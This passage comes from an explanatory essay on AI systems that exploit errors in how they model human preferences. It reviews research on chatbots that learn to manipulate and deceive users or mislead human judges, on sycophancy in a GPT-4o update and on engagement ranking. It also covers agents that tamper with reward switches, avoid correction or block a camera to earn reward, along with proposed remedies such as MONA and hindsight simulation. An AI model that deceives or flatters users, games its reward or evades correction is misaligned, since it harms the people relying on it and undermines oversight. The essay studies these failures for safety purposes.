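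Their attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. They first added ordinary safety examples to each round of training. These didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. They did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made it look safer than it was. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem in any case, since the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on them as before training.

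The other approach had a second language model check the conversations and remove harmful ones from the examples to imitate. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the removed conversations as examples to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking situation, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking. When the tool failed to get tickets for a film festival, for instance, the chatbot suggested that reading so many subtitles might be tiring. The checking model often missed this kind of steering, although it could see the error and had instructions to look for hidden ones. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) compares the problem to whack-a-mole, because removing each form of manipulation leaves the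 incentive in place.

Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under this training. The experiments involved no real users, so they show what the training does if some users approve of harmful replies, but not how many real users would approve.

### Convincing human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used real people only to judge the results. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model based on earlier human judgements of similar arguments and once with a general reward model based on people's comparisons of chatbots. For programming, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests,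 because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

The judges were 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each question or ten minutes for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after feedback training.

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
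|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, so almost all of the extra approval was undeserved. The judges had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote, although the model had never seen those tests.

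Taken at face value, this fits the two-model picture well. The reward for programming correlated more strongly with people's judgements (0.59) than real correctness did (0.49). The model learned to produce programs that would satisfy such judges, and the training counted a program as correct if it passed simple tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often.

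Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training code. The reward models were given the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage. The model in training was given only the start of the passage, under 500 tokens (word fragments) of an average of about 5,000. In 86–88% of cases, this excerpt didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore do little except guess and argue well, and the reward model had no way to detect this. In reruns of the original set-up, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

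Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward models' information was deliberately limited because human judges also work with limited information, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

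The rerun is a strong reason not to treat the question-answering figures as typical of feedback training, but it doesn't fully explain them. Chandna and colleagues attribute the problem entirely to the missing text. Yet when they kept the newer model and cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of language model, or another of their changes, must also have affected the results. They did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment, but they found that the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to check.

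The human results still show that a model can become more convincing to real people without becoming more accurate, but not how often this happens when a model could earn the same reward by being right. The evidence on the questions points to a proxy error that the missing text made much worse. The programming result is closer to a gap between models, because the reward reproduced a known weakness in how people check programs and the trained model then got past real checkers with that weakness.

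### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 an approval signal contributed to a failure in a widely used chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

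OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company admitted that an update to GPT-4o had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, it said, the model leaned towards replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The news summary *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that the new signal weakened the influence of other reward models. Some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given different versions. Users liked the new version, which helped persuade the company to release it.

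The A/B tests used much the same kind of evidence as the training. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a flattering model will tend to do better in a test that counts favourable reactions. Thumbs-up ratings may also favour agreement more than paid raters' judgements do. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people are especially likely to reward agreement when they rate answers to their own questions, because they often believe the mistake in the question, but they haven't tested this.

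The episode is strong evidence of a proxy error in a deployed system, because users approved of replies that OpenAI later judged to be bad for them. It also has most of the features of a gap between models, since flattery wins approval and training treated approval as success. But OpenAI's account doesn't compare the update with an otherwise identical one without the thumbs data, so it can't show how much of the change came from that data. It also doesn't show whether the model flattered users selectively, based on information about them, as the chatbot did in the simulation by Williams and colleagues.

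Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known incidents in which chatbots encouraged vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This fits their simulations, but a handful of incidents can't establish that the training caused them. The chatbots might have responded the same way without it, and other companies may use similar feedback without saying so.

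### Ranking posts by engagement

Recommender systems on social media often have the two parts in plain view. One part predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways, such as liking it, replying or sharing it. Another gives each kind of reaction a weight. The score of a post is then

the sum, over reactions, of the chance of that reaction × its weight

This is Taylor's formula with posts as the actions. The forecaster is P, and the weights correspond to Q because they set how much each reaction counts as evidence that the post was worth showing. An angry reply counts as much as a grateful one unless the designers distinguish between them. Engineers can check the forecasts against users' daily behavior, but checking the weights requires some other measure of what users want.

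Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used such a measure in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for users with the most recent posts from accounts those users followed, and asked the users about both. The ranking showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users said that such posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking picked for them.

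For political posts, then, the weights assign the wrong values to people's reactions. A more accurate forecaster would probably make this worse, because it would be better at finding posts that provoke replies from people who would rather not have seen them. In that sense, the audit is evidence of an exploitable gap in a deployed system. It is better evidence than the GPT-4o episode in one respect, because the researchers asked users directly instead of relying on their clicks.

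The audit of Twitter can't show that the ranking changed what users wanted or how they behaved. A system can pick posts that provoke people without making them easier to provoke later. To detect such a change, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different rankings and follow them over time. Williams and colleagues cite earlier work on recommender systems which found that maximising user feedback can create an incentive to influence users in harmful ways, but the audit didn't test for this.

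Survey answers are also only behaviour, and someone has to decide how to interpret them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues found that ranking posts by users' stated preferences would reduce the anger and hostility in their feeds, but might also show them more posts they already agreed with. Whether that would be an improvement depends on whether people who say they prefer posts they agree with are reporting what they want or, like the raters who choose flattery, only what is pleasant to read.

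## Designs meant to remove the incentive

Surveys and similar checks are meant to make the inference model more accurate. Engineers can also leave that model as it is and change the training or planning so that the AI gains nothing by exploiting the model's errors.

### Planning as if the person could not be influenced

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to find where such gains come from. Arrows in these diagrams show how decisions, rewards and everything else affect one another. However capable an AI is, it can have a reason to change something only if the arrows lead from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee that the AI has a reason to change it.

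By pouring the cup, the breakfast assistant can influence the person's response, which affects its estimate of what the person likes and, through that estimate, its score. Everitt and colleagues study a similar problem called feedback tampering, in which an AI influences the feedback that trains or updates its reward function.

In one example, an agent in a small grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. Two switches set whether each kind of object counts as +1 or −1, and at the start they wrongly reward rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the switches, but the agent can also flip a switch by standing on it.

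| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Sets both switches to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike |
| Judges the future by its present reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its behaviour | Leaves the switches alone but avoids the user |
| Judges the future by its present reward function, and plans as if no correction will come | Leaves the switches alone and doesn't avoid the user |
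| Treats the user's correction as evidence of the intended reward function | Goes to the user as soon as possible, if it knows the user is trustworthy |

The agent in the third row is safe because it plans on the false assumption that its current reward function will govern everything it does later. It therefore gains nothing by preventing a correction. This works if the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and scores only the state of the world. However, the agent does not prepare for a new goal. While fetching rocks, it might wedge a diamond into a corner and be unable to retrieve it after the correction.

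The agent in the last row learns as an assistance game requires, so the designers have to supply its inference model. Everitt and colleagues point out that the usual Boltzmann rule does not describe feedback that the agent has tampered with. Even with a correct rule, the agent has an incentive to get more information and might do so by interrogating the user forcefully.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, make a false assumption about the person instead. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by changing it deliberately. People's political beliefs are an example. A path-specific objective counts an action's effects on the reward, except for those that pass through the delicate part. To calculate it, the designers choose a default action and score every other action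 as if the delicate part had developed as it would after the default. (The counterfactual agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested is a special case.)

In the paper's simplest test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. The path-specific agent scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, so that path is worth nothing and the agent takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. The agent therefore has no incentive to push the person in, but also no reason to be careful near the river.

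We can apply the same method to the breakfast assistant, with asking as the default action and the person's response as the delicate part. The score becomes

score(a) = the sum, over responses h, of P(h | asking) × V(h, a)

When the assistant asks, half the people say "coffee", so pouring scores 0.5 × 2.19 + 0.5 × 1.27 = 1.73 instead of 2.10. Asking also scores 1.73, so the assistant no longer gains by pouring.

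This design deliberately mismatches the two models. The assistant knows that people keep nine in ten poured cups, but it plans as if pouring had no effect on their response. It ends up exactly as indifferent as the assistant that used one wrong model for both learning and planning. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a related design, which scores everything by the person's initial preferences, as an attempt to make the system "unaware" of its capacity to influence them.

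The mismatch stops the AI from searching for errors in its inference model, but the AI can still encounter them. If pouring is slightly quicker than asking, the assistant will pour, and the real average will fall to 1.50 as before.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that actions chosen without an incentive to change it are unlikely to do harm. They simulate recommender systems to show what happens without stability. Users become more interested in the topics they see, and those who get good recommendations visit more often. Every ten steps, the training replaces the worst systems with copies of the best, which favours systems that make their users' tastes more predictable.

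The researchers then chose which systems to copy by scoring them as if users' tastes had not changed, or had changed only as they would under a simple default. Tastes drifted less, accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. But even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed people the same topics more often.

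A path-specific objective protects people when the main danger is an AI that looks for ways to influence them, but much less when ordinary good service also changes them. It also requires a believable forecast of how people would have behaved after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't provide this forecast for effects over several steps, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

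### Judging each step, or waiting for the outcome

The breakfast assistant profits from pouring because its score comes later, from an estimate that the poured cup has distorted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this kind of profit by training each step separately. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action if it leads to high total reward over all the steps that follow. MONA favours an action only for

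the immediate reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, made without seeing the results. The agent can still learn to pursue distant goals, but only through steps that look useful to the overseer. An overseer who knew that people keep a cup once it is poured would approve of asking first, and the assistant's later confidence about coffee would not raise the score for pouring.

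Farquhar and colleagues prove that this training gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent can still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

In the first experiment with MONA, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward first for writing correct tests and then for the share of those tests that its program passed. It earned nothing for tests that covered the problem well. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and programs that passed them but did badly on hidden, high-quality tests. With MONA and the same rewards, it scored lower on its own tests but better on the hidden ones. The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, so the size of the effect may differ in normal use.

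Another experiment tested how far ahead an agent can safely look. An agent in a grid with two boxes earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and the task ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole and earn 2 points. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to do this. An agent that optimised one step at a time, given good approval, pushed in a single box as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task. Even with a lot of noise, it still did the task without blocking the camera over a range of horizons.

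The protection disappears if the approval depends on results. In a third experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them using only the summaries. The model wasn't supposed to use the applicant's nationality, but doing so would have raised its reward. Under MONA, nationality didn't affect the decisions. The researchers then based their approval of each summary on how well a fixed model did when deciding from it. The summaries soon carried hints of nationality again, through how favourably they described the applicant.

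MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. Partly for this reason, they recommended in 2025 that developers study the method for future systems rather than use it on current ones.

MONA's larger limitation for the problem of two human models is that much manipulation takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve sycophancy, because a flattering reply earns approval immediately. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval mostly did their harm in one or two messages, so MONA would have done little to prevent it.

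A short horizon can make things worse. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises a user's engagement now but lowers their trust later. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait every time, while one that looks further ahead can learn to avoid it. They report that this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, take the opposite approach and delay the rating until the evaluator has seen an outcome. In ordinary feedback training, people rate a chatbot's advice by predicting how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the user does next and the result, and then the evaluator rates the advice. The simulation may be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what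 the chatbot told the user, so raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's rating.

The main test uses a shopping assistant that can see the features and prices of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys a product that lacks a required feature gets −1. Otherwise, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product costs $400 gives 0.8.

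Liang and colleagues trained the assistants with ratings from another language model. As training on immediate ratings went on, simulated customers' satisfaction rose but their true utility fell. One assistant told a customer who needed an 8K television that two televisions had that resolution, when none did.

The researchers then compared the two kinds of training in a study with 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They asked a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and immediately rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

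| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is some of the best evidence for any of the remedies, because the researchers assigned the requirements and didn't have to infer what people wanted from their reactions. The two chatbots' immediate ratings were nearly the same, so people's first impressions could not reveal the problem. The study covered only simple purchases with clear outcomes, and Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulation.

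The two remedies conflict because MONA keeps outcomes away from the judge, while hindsight simulation depends on them. Farquhar and colleagues argue that for very capable systems it will be safer to judge without outcomes and deal with sycophancy by other means, because an agent that gets credit for outcomes can learn to produce misleading ones.

Hindsight works in the shopping study because the chatbot can change what customers expect from a television but not which resolution they need. In the drug example, a person who rates the AI after a forced dose has also seen the outcome, but the dose itself may be the reason for the high rating.

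### Depending less on one model of the person

A designer who distrusts the inference model can have the AI plan for several ways the model might be wrong. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a proxy reward, which only approximates the true one, and a reference policy, which is an existing way of behaving. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r when the AI follows the reference policy. The AI then looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across all reward functions consistent with that correlation.

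They prove a lower limit on how much a new policy improves the true reward. If we scale both rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, then

true improvement ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²)

where g is the gain in the proxy reward and D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new behaviour departs from the old.

Suppose that 50% of a chatbot's replies are plain, 49% are warm and 1% are manipulative. The proxy is raters' approval, which is −1 for plain replies and +1 for the others. Switching entirely to warm replies or entirely to manipulative ones raises average approval by 1. With r = 0.9, the results are very different.

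| New behaviour | Gain in proxy reward | D | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always warm | 1 | 1.04 | +0.8 |
| Always manipulative | 1 | 99 | −3.4 |

Approval tracked the true reward well overall, but manipulative replies could still be terrible because they were so rare that they hardly affected the correlation. The method therefore prefers the warm replies. This is useful against an AI that searches for unusual situations where its inference model fails, as in the case Hong and colleagues constructed with a tiny interval of numbers.

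Liu and colleagues tested the method in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and tomato watering. They also tested it on a language model trained with a small reward model, using a larger one to represent the true reward. Their method did better in the worst case than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy, and was competitive with it on the true reward.

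The guarantee depends on r, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r in each setting and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. If r is too high, the AI relies too much on the proxy, and if it is too low, the AI may be too cautious to be useful. To reduce the caution, they also tried assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This helped when they had the right features, but it helped less when the true reward included features missing from the list.

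An AI can also try to help without estimating preferences. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes an assistant that maximises how much the person's actions affect what happens later. Its measure, effective empowerment, adds up the mutual information between the person's present action and future states. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing tells you about another. If someone picks one of two doors at random, the mutual information between the door and the room they enter is 1 bit when the doors lead to different rooms and 0 bits when they lead to the same room.

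Suppose the breakfast assistant's drinks for the month follow whatever the person says or does in the trial. Half of the people say "coffee" when asked, so asking gives 1 bit of information. Nine in ten keep a poured cup, so pouring gives only 0.47 bits. The assistant asks because that gives more information. It makes this choice without any theory of what a kept cup means, so it has no Q to exploit.

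The same example shows a weakness in the measure. Someone who always says "coffee" because they love coffee gives 0 bits, even if they get exactly what they want, and the assistant would score higher if it made them waver. The paper proves that empowerment over a long enough horizon puts a lower limit on the person's average reward, but the proof assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, that their possible goals are spread evenly and that every state is reachable. The guarantee that the assistant helps therefore still depends on a human model, even though the assistant can run without one. In the paper's experiments, the method beat earlier ones at clearing obstacles in a gridworld and also worked in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

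### Which preferences should count

Even if an AI has a perfect model of a person, it may be unclear what it should do if that person's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant may know exactly what Alice wanted before and what she wants now, and still not know which preference to follow. If it can also influence what she wants, it can affect which preferences it will have to satisfy.

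To study such cases, they define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model in reinforcement learning, with a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for what follows each action, and one reward function. The dynamic version has one reward function for each state of mind the person could be in, and its rule also gives the chance that an action will be followed by a change in the person's state of mind. A case is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach.

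In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates being shown them at +100. If the AI then leaves him alone, he returns to his original self. Suppose that being left alone is always worth 0, that Bob starts as his original self and that there are three rounds. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives the AI might have.

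| Whose preferences count | Score for showing Bob conspiracy theories every round | What the AI does | General weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Shows them | Rewards changing people into someone easier to satisfy |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | Shows them | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | Leaves him alone | Can lock people into their first preferences |
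| Those Bob would have had without the AI | −300 | Leaves him alone | Can't help people improve on that course |
| Bob's at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Not allowed | Leaves him alone | Often rules out everything except doing nothing |
| Bob's now, looking one round ahead | −100 in the first round | Leaves him alone | Chooses clickbait |
| Those the designers consider correct | −300 or 300 | Depends on the designers | Someone has to decide what is correct |
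| All those Bob could come to have, none of which may be worse off | Not allowed | Leaves him alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues say that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning resemble the first row, and that the usual way of training chatbots on feedback resembles the second. Hindsight feedback also resembles the second row if the outcome changes the preferences people use to judge it.

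Under several objectives, the AI leaves Bob alone, which seems right, but the same objectives give bad results in other cases. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, an AI that followed his initial preferences would have kept him one. If he had changed his mind by chance, it would have turned him back.

A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that following earlier preferences can also change a person. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but once he was a poet he would hate it and rate every round at −10. An AI that followed his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there. An AI that followed the preferences he would have had without it would do the same, because without it he would still have dreamed of being a poet. Carroll and colleagues place path-specific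 objectives in this second group, so an AI can plan as if it had no influence over someone's preferences and still change them for the worse.

The numbers also don't determine which influence is acceptable. Piano lessons that Bob hated at first and later treasured could have exactly the same mathematics as the conspiracy theories, just as a sock could take the place of heroin in the drug example, so someone has to judge the kind of influence involved.

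These difficulties arise even though Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows all of the person's possible preferences and how its actions would change them. Making P and Q agree, or even making both perfect, would remove the incentive to provoke misleading evidence, but would not settle whether the AI should satisfy the preferences the person has now or those they could come to have.

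The objective in the last row of the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows influence only if the result is at least as good as if the AI had done nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI picks one that can't be improved according to one set of preferences without becoming worse according to another. This could allow some teaching or therapy. It rules out showing Bob any conspiracy theories, because that would be worse than doing nothing according to his original preferences, even if his later ones favor it. The more a person's possible preferences disagree, the less the AI may do. If no useful policy passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers reconsider whether to build the system at all.
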